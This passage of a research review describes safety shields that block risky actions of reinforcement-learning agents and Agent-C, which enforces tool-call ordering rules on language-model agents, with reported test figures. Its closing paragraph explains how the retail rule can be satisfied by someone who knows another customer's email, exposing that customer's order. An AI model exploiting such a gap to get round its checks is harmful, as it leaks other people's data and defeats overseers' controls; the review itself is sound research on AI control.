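A very cautious shield can stop an agent from finishing its task. When the rover's shield used a single belief and a strict threshold, no runs failed, but only 16 per cent finished. When it used only the latest observation and a threshold of 0.5, 97 per cent of runs finished safely, 3 per cent failed and none got stuck. The trained network was evidently already good at this task, so most of the blocking was unnecessary.

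A shield that looks further ahead can help keep an agent from getting stuck. Scarbro and Mangal's shield checks whether an action is likely to be safe now, but not whether the agent will have a permitted action after the next observation. The belief-support shield does, but only for an agent that starts in a winning region. Actions that gather information also help. In one run of Carr and colleagues' escape task, the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent instead scanned the grid, which narrowed down where the other robot might be.

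### Shields for systems with unknown probabilities

Several papers from 2026 study shields that permit limited risk for agents that can fully observe the state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck et al., 2026) shows that limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough to limit the overall risk. In one of its examples, the probability of failure can be as low as 0.1. It rises to 0.19 if the agent takes either one of two risky actions, and to 0.271 if it takes both.

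They also prove that a shield can't always enforce a limit on overall risk without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose an agent enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or take an action that leads to certain failure, and the limit on the overall probability of failure is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. When the agent proposes the fatal action in room 1, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in room 2. Permitting the action in both rooms allows a policy to exceed the limit, but blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

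*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a shield that gives the agent a budget of permitted risk. The agent must decide in advance how to divide this budget among the states that might come next. In the two-room example, it could assign all the risk to room 1 and none to room 2. With this extra information, the shield can permit every policy that meets the limit and no others.

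They combine this with probability intervals learned from samples, much as Scarbro and Mangal do for perception. In their tests, shields that used a single estimate of each probability often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields met it, but with too few samples the intervals were so wide that no shield could be built. The samples came from a simulator, so the method doesn't make it safe to collect them in the real world.

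In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent learns. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent can't collect the data that would narrow the range. An optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and permits the action, which may exceed the limit during training. If every action exceeds the limit, their shield permits the safest one and those close to it, so the agent always has an action available but may take more risk than the limit allows.

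### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Researchers now apply similar filters to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents may do. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. For example, a customer-service agent must look up a user's account before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that account. Agent-C records past calls and their results, and checks whether each proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the model must generate another.

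In tests on retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Even with the blocking, the share of tasks that the agents completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

Agent-C does not need a probabilistic model of the language model or the user, because it can read the calls and the tools' records directly. Its guarantee applies to those records. In the retail example, the rule requires that a search by email address succeed and that the result match the order's owner. Someone who knows another customer's email address could satisfy this rule, and the agent would then show them that customer's order without breaking any rule.
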